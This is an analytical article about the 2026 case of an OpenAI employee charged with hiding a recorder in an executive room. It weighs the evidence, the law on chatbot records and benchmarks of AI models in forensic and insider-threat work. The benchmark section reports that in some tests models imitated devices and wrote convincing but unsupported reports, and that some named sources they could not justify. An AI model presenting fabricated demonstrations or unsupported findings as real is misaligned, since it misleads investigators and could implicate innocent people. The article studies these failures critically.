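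OpenAI had no camera in the executive conference room at the time. Gioino reports that cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded Alfozan near the room on 10 days in September, about half of the month's 21 working days. On 28 September he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. The footage was recorded before anyone knew about the device, and OpenAI's staff presumably went back to it after 30 September. Anyone who knew Alfozan could have recognised him without AI, although software that searches video for a particular face or person would have saved many hours.

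How suspicious the footage is depends on facts that are not public, including where Alfozan worked and how many other employees with no business in the room appeared near it as often. Ten days would be unremarkable if his desk was nearby, but four hours outside an executive meeting room would be hard to explain if he worked on another floor. Investigators usually count one person's appearances over a month after they have identified a suspect, so the ten days probably strengthened an existing suspicion. The footage from 28 September is more likely to have started it, because anyone who knew the compile date would have watched that day first.

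Gioino does not say what time of day the firmware was compiled. If it was compiled shortly before or during those four hours, that would match Alfozan's movements much more closely than a shared date does.

Prosecutors also rely on Alfozan's lack of authority to enter the room or join meetings there. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it. OpenAI would have known this from its own rules and booking records, again without AI. Nearly everyone else at the company also lacked that authority, so this alone cannot identify anyone. But investigators who listed everyone near the room on 28 September could have set aside the executives, their assistants and their guests, perhaps leaving a short list.

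The September footage has one large gap. The Department of Justice says it showed Alfozan "near" the room, but nobody has described footage of him entering the room or putting anything behind the television before the discovery. Pearl described a clip from the recorder's own camera, which could fill that gap only if it dated from between 28 and 30 September. The clip would also be hard to reconcile with the agent's statement that nobody could recover any files from the card.

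### 5 and 6 October

By 5 October the room had a camera. According to Gioino, it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television at 1:20:47 p.m. that day. The device was no longer there. The complaint includes a still from the video, and a colleague could have identified him from it in seconds.

The footage is good evidence that he was interested in that spot, since someone with no business in the room is unlikely to look there by chance. It is weaker evidence that he had put the recorder there. Someone looking for a cable or a socket might do the same, as might a curious employee who had heard that security had found something. The strength of the evidence depends partly on how well OpenAI had kept the discovery quiet, which the company has not discussed.

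On or about the same day, Alfozan allegedly left his bag unattended in a printer room. OpenAI's security staff searched it and found his wallet, his identification and the second device, a recording board from the same maker as the first. They removed the board. Linking it to Alfozan did not require an AI model, because his identification was in the same bag.

The wallet ties Alfozan to the second device, but the charge concerns the recorder behind the television. Prosecutors need more than a shared brand to connect the two, because the boards are cheap and common among engineers. Identical firmware, a shared encryption key or matching network settings would be strong evidence. Public accounts describe the devices only as similar.

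Alfozan told the company that he had lost the bag, and he picked it up from the lost and found at around noon the next day. He then wrote to report that someone had stolen a credit card, about $500 in cash, earphones, headphones, sunglasses and a power bank from it. He did not list a recording board. Prosecutors can argue that he left it out to avoid drawing attention to it. The omission could also be innocent, since few people would bother to report a $14 board, although he did report a power bank.

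The theft report could also help the defence. If it was accurate, somebody took things from the bag while he didn't have it, and a lawyer could argue that the same person might have put something in. That argument would be weak if the board carried his fingerprints or matched files on his computer, but stronger if nobody had filmed the search or recorded who handled the bag. His lawyers do not appear to have made the argument in public.

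They could also challenge the search. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, restricts the government and not private companies, so an employer can usually open an unattended bag and give the police what it finds. The amendment can still apply if the company was in effect acting for the government. To decide that, federal courts in California ask whether officials knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searchers wanted to help the police or had their own purposes. OpenAI had an obvious purpose of its own, because it had found a hidden recorder five days earlier. A challenge would probably fail, but it would not be frivolous, because by Gioino's account the company seems to have been cooperating with the FBI by then.

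### When OpenAI began to suspect him

The sequence below combines dates from the Justice Department, Gioino, Forlini and Bot Mutiny with McKay's (2026) report of the request to seal the case, in *OpenAI Bugging Suspect Booked One-Way Flight to Saudi Arabia, Prosecutors Say*. The actions attributed to Alfozan are allegations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks the productivity tool about rooms and executive meetings |
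| September | Cameras record him near the room on 10 days |
| 24 to 30 September | Someone uses his wife's chatbot account to ask about building and hiding a recorder |
| 28 September | Someone compiles the first device's firmware; Alfozan is near the room from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. |
| 30 September | OpenAI finds the first device |
| By 5 October | The room has a camera, and OpenAI is apparently working with the FBI |
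| 5 October | Alfozan looks behind the television; security staff find the second device in his bag |
| 6 October | Alfozan collects the bag at about noon and reports a theft |
| 8 October | Prosecutors ask a judge to keep the case sealed |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests Alfozan, and OpenAI dismisses him |

OpenAI has not said when it first suspected Alfozan, or when it put him on leave, cut off his network access and took back his equipment.

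The bag narrows the dates a little. Alfozan was in the offices on 5 October and could still collect his property there the next day. A company does not usually let an employee it has suspended over a hidden recorder return to the lost and found, so his leave probably began after noon on 6 October. He probably lost his network access and equipment then too, because losing either would have alerted him that something was wrong. Less noticeable restrictions could have started earlier.

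Security staff must have suspected Alfozan once they found a second recorder beside his identification in the bag. They removed the recorder and let him have the bag back, apparently without confronting him, which suggests that they wanted to keep him unaware. OpenAI therefore first suspected him at some point between 30 September and the search of the bag, on or about 5 October.

Some evidence points to the earlier part of that window. In OpenAI's public statement, the company identified the employee before it referred the case to the FBI. In Gioino's account, OpenAI began cooperating with the FBI after the discovery and, it seems, before the camera was in the room. If both accounts have the order right, OpenAI had a name before it filmed Alfozan on 5 October and before it searched his bag. But either account may be imprecise about the order.

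But Alfozan was able to get into the room, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't already suspect him, since it would have had good reason to keep a suspect out. Investigators could also have left the room accessible on purpose to see who would come back for the recorder. The new camera looks like part of such a plan, but it doesn't show whether they already had a suspect, because a trap could help them find one or get proof against one.

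It seems somewhat more likely than not that Alfozan was at least on a short list by 5 October. OpenAI had five days, a two-day window for the installation and plenty of camera footage, so it would be surprising if nobody had looked at the footage by then. That makes it fairly plausible that OpenAI used the models before the search of the bag. It does not show that OpenAI used them before looking at the September footage, which it already had on the day it found the device. People may have looked at the footage because the models gave them a date, or they may have looked at it first and then used the models to check their suspicions.

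OpenAI could probably settle this by comparing the time someone first looked up Alfozan by name with the models' output. Video systems and staff databases usually log who searched for what, so the company should be able to find that time, but nobody has published it or the output.

The decision to arrest him came no later than 8 October, when prosecutors told the judge that publicity "might jeopardize" the arrest, according to McKay, who relays Bloomberg's reporting. By then they could cite the footage of him behind the television and the contents of the bag, and they no longer needed whatever had first led OpenAI to him.

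Prosecutors have since added evidence that is very unlikely to have helped identify Alfozan. They allege that his personal computer held audio files, and that he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Investigators presumably searched the computer only around the time of the arrest or later. If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, they may be stronger evidence at trial than anything in the original complaint, because they would show that conversations from OpenAI reached Alfozan's computer.

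The defence seems to have changed its emphasis as this evidence grew. In October Alfozan's lawyer William Pernik promised to investigate "who was responsible", which left room to argue that it was somebody else. Pearl reports that by November his lawyers were calling him a tinkerer "without any more nefarious intentions". That is closer to disputing why he did something than whether he did it, but he has pleaded not guilty and conceded nothing. The description may not help him much at trial, because the Wiretap Act does not require a harmful motive. Someone who deliberately recorded colleagues out of curiosity would still have broken the law. The description would matter more at sentencing, or if the jury thought he had built a gadget and never meant to record anyone.

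### The questions to the productivity tool

The productivity tool was an internal OpenAI AI agent, according to Gioino. Such an agent answers employees' questions by searching company systems such as calendars, directories and documents. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked it about building addresses, the size and calendars of meeting rooms, and where executives and outside partners met. Bot Mutiny reports that the BBC dated the questions from 17 August to 16 September, so the last came 12 days before the estimated installation.

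Individually, most of these questions are ones any employee might ask before booking a room. Forlini reports that Alfozan also described himself as working on OpenAI's "Agents Platform", so his lawyers could argue that he had professional reasons to try out an agent. The questions about where executives met are harder to explain, because he had no part in those meetings. They suggest an interest in such rooms weeks before anyone allegedly asked a chatbot how to build a recorder, but they cannot tie him to the device because none of them is about one.

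An employer can easily read such questions. Employees sign in to a workplace tool with their company account, and the tool stores the text of each question with the name and the time. An administrator can search or export the logs. The Stored Communications Act, the federal law that protects stored messages, makes an exception for whoever provides the service, and company policies usually warn employees that they have no privacy on work systems. California's privacy law also requires the company to tell staff what kinds of data it collects. An employer may voluntarily give its internal logs to the FBI, because the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosure cover only services offered to the public.

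OpenAI has not said how it found these questions or when it gave them to the FBI. It would not have needed a warrant or anyone's permission to search the logs, and could have begun on the day it found the device, so the logs are one of the more plausible places for a model to have produced an early lead. A search for the room's name would find only the people who had typed it. A model could read thousands of employees' questions and pick out those that showed unusual interest in executive meetings, though it would also pick out questions from assistants, event planners and new employees looking for a room.

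OpenAI may also have had some warning of Alfozan's questions before it found the device. Fortune asked the company about this, but OpenAI had not replied when Gioino's article appeared. If a monitoring system had flagged the questions in August or September, AI might deserve some credit for spotting him early, and the company some blame for not acting. More probably, nobody noticed the questions until the discovery of the recorder made them significant.

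### The chatbot account

The other set of questions, from 24 to 30 September, was about building and hiding a recorder. These questions went to an ordinary chatbot through an account linked to Alfozan's wife. Some of the later ones were about making more units. They are consistent with the second device, and may be part of why OpenAI told reporters that the employee had planned to install more devices.

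The most important questions are those of 27 and 28 September, which prosecutors say concerned the first device's header and MAC address. Staff did not find the device until the 30th, so whoever typed the questions cannot have learned these details from OpenAI's investigation. The first six of a MAC address's 12 characters usually identify the maker, and the other six allow about 16.7 million combinations. Checking whether the full address appears in the chat log takes no AI. If it does appear, a coincidence is extremely unlikely, and the person using the account almost certainly had the recorder or was working with someone who did.

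This links the device to the account but does not show who was typing. Prosecutors say the account referred to Alfozan's own chatbot account and shared several identifiers with it, including internet addresses. Couples who live together normally share an internet address and often a computer, so some of that overlap would exist whoever typed the questions. Use of the account from OpenAI's offices, or when only Alfozan was at home, would be stronger evidence that he was typing. Public reports do not cover this, and the complaint does not charge his wife.

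Investigators can get a private chatbot history from a person's phone or computer, with a search warrant or the owner's consent, or from the company that runs the chatbot. They normally get a warrant to obtain the text of the conversations from the company, which requires them to show a judge probable cause. A subpoena or a less demanding court order is enough for details such as the account holder's name and when the account connected. Investigators can also require the company to preserve the records for 90 days while they apply. Congress wrote these rules in 1986 with email and remote data storage in mind, and courts have not fully settled how they apply to chatbots.

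Nobody has said how the FBI obtained the questions. The internet addresses and shared identifiers suggest that the questions came from the company's records, because a chat history on a laptop would not normally include those details. The complaint already described the questions when prosecutors took the case to court, at most about nine days after OpenAI found the device. In an urgent case, the FBI could get a warrant and a reply in that time, though many take longer.

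The speed would be easier to explain if the chatbot was ChatGPT, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The press release does not name the chatbot, but that is weak evidence against ChatGPT because the complaint does not name OpenAI either, calling it "Company 1". If the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI was both the victim and the keeper of the records. The law lets a provider look at the messages it stores, and disclose them where necessary to protect its own rights or property. An FBI agent who already suspected Alfozan would look for accounts connected with him and find his wife's. OpenAI could instead have searched its customers' conversations for the device's MAC address and arrived at Alfozan without having suspected him before.

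That would fit well with OpenAI's statement that it had worked out "where it had come from". It would mean that the company had searched its customers' private conversations to solve a crime against itself. Many customers would object to that, which would give OpenAI a reason to say little about its method. There is no direct evidence that it did this. Even if it did, the decisive step would have been a text search, with the models perhaps suggesting what to search for.

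The headline of Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* adds that "AI helped catch him". Both halves could be true, but AI could have helped in two different ways. A chatbot company's record of a user's questions is evidence in the same way as a phone company's list of calls, and would be just as useful if an FBI agent read it all on paper. OpenAI instead claims that its models analysed evidence and thereby helped to identify a person. For the chatbot and the productivity tool, prosecutors have publicly described stored records, which support OpenAI's claim only if a model found or interpreted them.

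### Other cases that used chatbot histories

Prosecutors had used chatbot histories before. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, they charged a man in October 2025 with starting a fire on New Year's Day that smouldered underground and became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They cited a picture of a burning forest and a fleeing crowd that he had allegedly generated with ChatGPT months before the fire, and a question he allegedly asked it soon after the fire began, about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start one. He pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors used the chatbot material mainly as evidence of his state of mind, while location data from his phone allegedly placed him near where the fire started.

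In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, FBI agents seized documents in which the defendant, a financial executive, discussed his legal position with Claude. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect them, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and partly because its users could not reasonably expect confidentiality from the company that runs it. The privilege would be even less likely to protect a chatbot history about building a recorder, since that has nothing to do with legal advice.

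In both cases the defendants had allegedly used the chatbots themselves, under their own names. Alfozan's prosecutors have the harder task of persuading a jury that he was the one using an account linked to his wife. Finding copies of the same conversations, or the code they produced, on his own computer might help them show this, but the MAC address cannot.

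## What tests and earlier cases show models can do in such an investigation

Nobody appears to have tested a model on a hidden recorder in a building full of possible suspects. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers tested models on three parts of such an investigation: reading compiled programs, answering forensic questions after a security incident, and finding a malicious employee in activity logs. The results make it easy to believe OpenAI's claim that it understood the device, but they give less support to the idea that a model could reliably identify the person who planted it.

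### Reading the recorder's program

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on how well models could analyze the recorder's firmware. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested models on 262 compiled programs. These came from 19 originals that experts had written in private, so no model could have seen the code in training. Each model received a compiled program, supporting files and standard analysis tools, and had to complete six tasks that required understanding the program, such as decoding an unknown file format. An automatic grader checked the results.

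OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks for 82% of the programs on which it produced a gradable result, taking 18 minutes on average. The next best models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, managed 31% and 27%. GPT-6 Astra produced nothing gradable for 81 of the 262 programs, mostly because its safeguards made it refuse. In a separate internal test without safeguards or a spending limit, it fully solved a program in 88% of attempts and solved 99% of the programs at least once in four attempts. OpenAI's investigators could presumably have used a similarly unrestricted version.

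Firmware was a small part of the test, with three programs in six versions. The programs had roughly 9,000 to 11,000 lines of code and contained encryption and decoy parts to mislead an analyst. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on the firmware, while Claude Fable 5.1 averaged less than two tasks out of six. GPT-6 Astra had no gradable firmware results in the public setting.

The recorder's own code was probably easier. Spence and colleagues also tried a private program of about 1,100 lines, and a version of a well-known public program with about 200 lines changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 solved both every time, in about ten minutes or less. A recorder built from published examples and the chip maker's standard software would resemble these more than the harder programs. But the two programs ran on ordinary computers, and the recorder's chip uses a less common processor design that analysis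 tools tend to handle less well. The results also wouldn't apply if the builder had encrypted the firmware and kept the key out of reach.

The test also shows why investigators would have had to check the model's answer. About one in eight of GPT-6 Astra's internal attempts scored below full marks, and for 69 programs some attempts succeeded and others failed. The researchers had a grader to identify the failures. Investigators examining an unknown recorder have no grader, but they could test some of a model's explanation by running the firmware on an identical board.

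*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 30 known security flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices, giving them only the flaws' catalogue numbers. A model had to find the right firmware, unpack it, get it running and trigger the flaw. Another model scored the evidence from 450 runs. The models were very good at collecting facts, averaging 13.9 points out of 15 on their best runs, but averaged only 3.7 out of 20 for getting the firmware to run. They succeeded in eight of the 150 combinations of model and flaw.

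In 45% of the runs, the model built an imitation of the device and demonstrated the flaw on that instead. The resulting reports were often coherent and convincing. For one flaw in Xiaomi devices, the firmware was publicly available, but in 14 of 15 runs the model assumed it was not and never tried to download it.

OpenAI's task was easier in one important way, because its staff had the device and did not need to find the firmware or imitate the hardware. The models He and colleagues tested were also weaker than GPT-6 Astra. But the same error could occur with a recorder. A model that could not read part of the firmware might describe how such recorders usually work, and a hurried reader could mistake that for a finding about this one. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) is more optimistic and concludes that a team of model agents can approach or reach expert level in firmware analysis. However,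 its tasks also mainly involved finding security flaws rather than explaining what a recorder does.

### Answering forensic questions

Investigators have to understand a program and also establish a sequence of events. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on the second task, using 25 exercises from platforms that train security analysts. Each model received evidence files, such as captured network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and could run forensic tools. It answered about nine questions per exercise on what had happened, and the researchers compared its answers with verified solutions.

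The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered 82% of the questions correctly on average, and GPT-5 answered 81%. But Claude got every question right in only eight of the 25 exercises, and GPT-5 in only five. Claude gave confident wrong answers to about 11% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 15%. Both failed on other questions by running out of turns or giving up. The most common reason for failure was that a question depended on an earlier one. For example, a model that had not extracted a malicious file could not determine what the file did.

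An investigation of the recorder would have had the same weakness. If a model got the installation date wrong, investigators would watch the wrong camera footage and could end up with the wrong list of people. The exercises also concerned attacks over a network, so they did not test the last step, picking a culprit from a company's staff.

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured how often models report an attack where there is none. They gave five models logs of what programs on a computer had done, in pieces of up to 400 lines, and asked whether each piece showed an attack. Some logs came from a public collection and others from the researchers' own machines. GPT-5 caught all ten attacks but also flagged 14% of the harmless pieces in one set and 8% in the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also caught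 all ten but flagged 86% and 80% of the harmless pieces.

Even the 8% is high, since it meant 12 false alarms in 145 pieces of log that together covered less than seven minutes of activity. The test was deliberately hard, because another detection program had already flagged half the harmless extracts by mistake. But the scoring was generous to the models in one respect, because a model got credit for catching an attack if it flagged any piece of the log containing it.

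GPT-5 did much worse when it had to find a particular kind of activity, detecting only two of 24 cases in which an attacker moved from one computer to another. So a model can miss real wrongdoing as well as raise false alarms, and a log search that found nothing would not have cleared anyone at OpenAI.

Both of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what OpenAI's models could do by September 2026. In tests by Jajodia and colleagues, the average score rose from 58% for GPT-4o to 81% for GPT-5. Spence and colleagues found a larger jump on compiled programs, from 4% fully solved by GPT-5.5 to 82% by GPT-6 Astra. Log analysis very likely improved too, but a model that reads code better may not be better at judging which unusual behaviour is innocent.

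### Picking out an employee

The test closest to identifying an employee is *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), which simulates 51 days of staff records at an invented company, including logins, messages, emails and file copying. About 96% of the 2,904 records were harmless. Ten models searched them a week at a time for suspicious employees, then read the full record of anyone they had flagged and gave a verdict. The main ranking scored the models on two culprits, a disgruntled employee and one who was stealing data.

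All ten models found both culprits, but they differed in how many innocent employees they flagged. In a trial on records from before any wrongdoing began, most of the models flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, or about 2%. The worst, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 39, or 81%. A ranking based only on whether a model caught the culprits would have scored all ten equally.

In the simulation, the data thief tricks an innocent colleague called Chris over the phone and then logs in to his account. Eight of the ten models correctly linked the call to the login, but still classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. The two that cleared him, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, gave weight to his working normally on his usual device that day.

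A model could easily make the same error with the chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife by assuming that the account holder was the person typing.

Flynt's models had to work out whether anybody was doing anything wrong, while OpenAI's investigators already knew that somebody had planted a recorder, in which room and on roughly what date, which should have made the search easier. OpenAI also had plenty of past behaviour for comparison, since Alfozan had worked there since July 2025, according to the Justice Department release summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). But Flynt's models had no camera footage or physical device to interpret, and their instructions described the planted clues. Real employees also do odd things for reasons that no simulation includes. Flynt's perfect detection rate is weak evidence about how often a model would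 find a real culprit, because the test had only two culprits and one simulated company.

### The reported search for leakers

In February 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who had leaked to the press. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff gave the system the text of a news article about the company's internal affairs. The system, which could search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails, looked for files or channels containing the published information and showed who had access to them.

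The account comes from one unnamed person. Palazzolo adds in the original report, *Source*, that the system compared articles with access logs. It is unclear whether the system ever caught anyone or how many innocent employees it flagged.

If the report is right, the model matched leaked information to internal documents, and the access records supplied the names of people who could open them. A journalist usually rewrites leaked material, so an ordinary text search might miss the original, but a language model can recognise the same information in other words. The access records' usefulness depends mostly on how many people could open the document. If 3,000 employees could read a memo, the system would produce 3,000 possible leakers, however well it had matched the text.

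In the recorder case, investigators had no article to match, so they would have had to start from something like a date, a network address or a file name. A model's ability to recognise reworded text is little help with those.

The report makes it more plausible that OpenAI's security staff already had a model connected to employees' records, and had some practice using it, when they found the recorder. That would help explain how they could have identified a suspect within days. The report is not evidence that the method is accurate.

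### Why a flagged name needs corroboration

Even a fairly accurate search for one culprit can produce mostly innocent suspects. In a company of 5,000, a model that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people would flag about 50 of them. Even if it also flagged the culprit, each person on its list would have only about a 2% chance of being guilty. The better models in Flynt's trial wrongly flagged innocent people about twice as often.

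Suppose investigators apply a second check, such as whether a person was in the building at a particular time, and 5% of innocent people would pass it by chance. If the two checks are independent, so that passing one makes an innocent person no more likely to pass the other, two or three of the 50 would remain.

The same result follows from multiplying odds. Before any check, the odds that a given employee is the culprit are 1 to 4,999. Each check multiplies them by the rate at which it picks out the guilty, divided by the rate at which it picks out the innocent. That is 100 for the first check and 20 for the second:

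(1 ÷ 4,999) × 100 × 20 ≈ 0.4

Odds of 0.4 to 1 equal a probability of about 29%. That justifies looking closely at someone, but that person is still more likely innocent than guilty. A third independent check as good as the second would raise the probability of guilt to about 89%.

All of this changes if the checks are not independent:

| Checks applied | Innocent people left | Chance that a given person left is the culprit |
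|---|---|---|
| First check only | About 50 | 2% |
| Second check, independent of the first | 2 or 3 | 29% |
| Second check, which half of those wrongly flagged also pass | About 25 | 4% |
| Second check, which repeats all the first one's mistakes | About 50 | 2% |

Clues from separate checks can easily share a cause. An employee whose desk is near the executive conference room will often appear on nearby cameras, may connect to the same part of the Wi-Fi network, and has reason to ask about meeting rooms. The position of the desk could explain all three clues.

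Asking a second model to read the same records is an especially weak check. In Flynt's test, eight of ten models blamed the same innocent man because the same login misled them. This would almost never have happened if their mistakes had been unrelated. An investigator who counted their verdicts as eight separate confirmations would have been very confident in the wrong conclusion.

The figures also favor the model because they are calculated as if it never misses the culprit. If each check flagged the guilty person only 80% of the time, and the misses were also independent, both checks would flag that person only 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, everyone still on the list would be innocent, and investigators might choose whoever looked most suspicious.

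Tests can hide this problem by making wrongdoing more common than it is in real life. Three of the roughly 50 employees in Flynt's company, or about 6%, were threats of some kind. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) made 1% of its log messages malicious. By comparison, one culprit among 5,000 employees is 0.02%. A false-alarm rate that is manageable in a small test can therefore produce too many false alarms to investigate in a real case.

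OpenAI could have avoided much of the difficulty by narrowing the search before using a model. If door records showed that only 300 people had been on the right floor when somebody installed the recorder, the same 1% error rate would produce about three innocent suspects, and the second check would usually clear all of them. This would protect innocent staff as much as a far better model would, but it is safe only if the installation date is right and nobody got in without leaving a record.

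An exact match between the recorder's full MAC address and one in a chat log is much stronger evidence than the checks in the example. A second recorder in a bag with somebody's identification is useful because having a desk near the room would not explain it. If a model gave OpenAI Alfozan's name before 5 October, what security staff allegedly found in his bag was the kind of evidence needed to corroborate it.

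A conviction would not show how good the model's analysis was, either. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked models to reconstruct which records an AI agent had cited when it acted in a simulated bank. One condition withheld the table that linked the agent's citation labels to the records, so in 28 cases the only justified answer was that the source could not be determined. Anthropic's Sonnet model named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers were correct. Agreement from a second model would not have replaced the missing table. A model could likewise have named the right employee at OpenAI without enough evidence, and checking this would require its full output and the records it saw.

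## How the press reported the AI claim

OpenAI's claim about its models was a small part of most early coverage. News agencies and large general outlets led with the arrest. Technology sites were more likely to mention the AI in their headlines, and some described its role differently than OpenAI had.

### The first three days

The comparison below covers nineteen articles from 13 to 15 October. It uses only their headlines and the short summaries that outlets print underneath or supply to search engines, because many readers see nothing else. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it gives only a rough picture. The articles are also not all independent. For example, two carry versions of the same Associated Press story, and two are from Fortune.

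The first AP version, which ABC News ran on 13 October, opened with the charge. It mentioned the models only in the fourth paragraph, in a quote from OpenAI's statement, and AP added nothing about how the company had used them. A later version, BNN Bloomberg's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), had a new headline but again led with the arrest.

Other general outlets made similar choices. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) led with the FBI, as did Forlini's first report for Fortune. *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding a ‘sophisticated recording device’* (Gold, 2026) kept the company's description of the recorder in quotation marks. The National's *OpenAI says Saudi citizen arrested over hidden recording device in office* (2026), a Bloomberg report, put the suspect's citizenship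 first. *Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found* (Pandey, 2026) did the same, and its summary mentions camera footage and chatbot searches as the evidence. *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* (Lacsina) and *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting recording device in executive conference room* (Quasim, 2026) kept to the prosecutors' account.

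Six articles mentioned the models in the headline or summary. Two appeared on the day of the announcement. One was Bonifacic's (2026) *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*, for Engadget, and the other was a report on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru with a headline crediting OpenAI's neural networks with helping to identify the employee. The other four, published on 15 October, were the Tom's Guide article, Cross's article for Auton AI News, Ofonagoro's (2026) *OpenAI’s Hidden Recorder Case*, subtitled "How AI Helped Investigators", and Park's (2026) *OpenAI Finds Hidden Recording Device, Asks Its AI What It Is*.

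*Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model* (Dellinger, 2026), also in the table, mentions OpenAI's models only in a parenthesis.

| Article | October | OpenAI's models in headline or summary? | Leads with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News (AP) | 13 | No | The charge |
| CBS News | 13 | No | The FBI arrest |
| Forlini, Fortune | 13 | No | The FBI arrest |
| Bonifacic, Engadget | 13 | Yes, as fact | The discovery |
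| PlayGround.ru | 13 | Yes, as fact | The discovery and the AI |
| BNN Bloomberg (AP) | 14 | No | The FBI arrest |
| The National (Bloomberg) | 14 | No | The suspect's citizenship |
| Gold, Scripps News | 14 | No | The arrest |
| Gioino, Fortune | 14 | No | The suspect's alleged chatbot use |
| Dellinger, Gizmodo | 14 | No | The suspect's background |
| TechSpot | 14 | No | The arrest |
| Sadler, Information Age | 14 | No | The arrest and alleged chatbot use |
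| Lacsina, Gulf News | 14 | No | The arrest |
| Pandey, Free Press Journal | 14 | No | The suspect's nationality |
| Quasim, The American Bazaar | 14 | No | The arrest |
| Tom's Guide | 15 | Yes, as fact | AI on both sides |
| Ofonagoro, eSecurity Planet | 15 | Yes, as fact | The AI |
| Cross, Auton AI News | 15 | Yes, as fact | The AI |
| Park, Explosion | 15 | Yes, attributed to OpenAI | The AI |

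Six of the nine articles from technology and gaming sites mentioned the models in the headline or summary, but none of the ten from general and business outlets did. The date may matter as much as the type of outlet, since all four articles from 15 October mentioned the models there, compared with two of the 15 from the first two days. By 15 October the arrest was old news, and OpenAI's statement could have given writers a new angle. With so few articles, the pattern could also be due to which ones were selected.

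Five of the six presented the models' involvement as fact, and none mentioned in the headline or summary that the details were unknown. The headline of Pearl's Gizmodo article on the models' role attributed the claim with just one word, "Says", but it also called the suspect a spy.

### What outlets took the story to be

Tom's Guide gave the most dramatic version of the AI claim. It wrote in its headline that the employee "allegedly" used AI to spy, but stated without qualification that AI "helped catch him". The article's opening lines do go on to report what "OpenAI says". The law encourages publishers to be more careful about the accusation, because a man wrongly called a spy can sue for defamation, whereas nobody is likely to sue over exaggerated praise for a company's software. Editors therefore have a much stronger reason to check that a headline qualifies an accusation than to check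 that it attributes a company's claim.

Engadget reported a more modest version of the claim. Bonifacic wrote that OpenAI asked its models "to figure out what the device was", which is the easiest part of the claim, and did not mention the identification of an employee.

Wired and Fortune concentrated on a different use of AI, the suspect's alleged use of a chatbot to plan the recording. This was easier to report because the court papers quoted the prompts, while the only source for the models' part in the investigation was OpenAI's own account. Gioino opened with a list of the prompts, including a request to "silence boot output". A hurried reader could easily confuse the two stories. Tom's Guide, for example, ran a headline about AI catching the employee above a summary that covered only how chatbots allegedly helped to plan the operation.

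The Justice Department presented the arrest as a national-security matter. The headline of its press release began with "Saudi National", and officials spoke of counterintelligence and stolen technology. Outlets that adopted this framing had little reason to discuss how OpenAI found its suspect. Some also went beyond the charge. The headline of Moon's later article, for example, applies "allegedly" to the employee's Saudi affiliation but states as fact that he secretly recorded meetings.

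Tom's Hardware put the board's $14 price in its headline, and Dellinger noted that Bloomberg had also identified it as a cheap hobbyist device. The price made OpenAI's word "sophisticated" look silly and the models' work look less impressive, but it is a poor guide to how hard the firmware was to analyse.

Dellinger was also the most openly sceptical about the AI. After describing the footage, the prompts and the bag, Dellinger suggested that "pretty standard detective work" had caught the suspect and added, "Everything has to be AI with these guys." Scepticism is a reasonable starting point when a company that sells AI credits its own product and publishes no details. But a complaint need not mention every lead, so the ordinary evidence in this one doesn't rule out that a model helped early on.

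Forlini made a similar point about OpenAI's motive, writing that the company was using the event to showcase its technology. The remark came near the end of the article, well after the charge and the description of the device. RuntimeWire addressed the evidence, writing that outsiders could not independently assess the models' role. This is the most useful of the three criticisms because it doesn't depend on guessing whether the company exaggerated.

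### How the claim changed in retelling

Cross made the largest error, writing that OpenAI found the recorder "using its own AI models". The article's next section correctly credits the countermeasures team, which found it in a sweep. OpenAI never claimed that its models had found anything hidden. The mistake matters because AI that could detect a concealed microphone would be a new kind of protection that other companies would want to buy. Using AI to help examine a recorder that people have already found is also useful, but much less surprising.

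Cross's headline, about using AI to "detect" insider threats, has the same problem. The article also divides the work between the models and the camera footage in a way that OpenAI has not. After explaining what the models did, it says the footage "filled in the rest", which implies that the models came first. Nobody outside the investigation knows the order. The article also calls the second device "identical" to the first, while prosecutors called it similar. To Cross's credit, the article says that OpenAI had not described its forensic methods.

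Park, by contrast, understated the claim. The article relied on reports by Engadget, Wired and Mashable, and it followed Engadget in saying that OpenAI used the models to identify the object. That part of the article left out the main point, which was that OpenAI said the models had helped it identify the employee. Park also declined to discuss any charges because the three reports lacked the full legal context, although the Justice Department had published the charge two days earlier.

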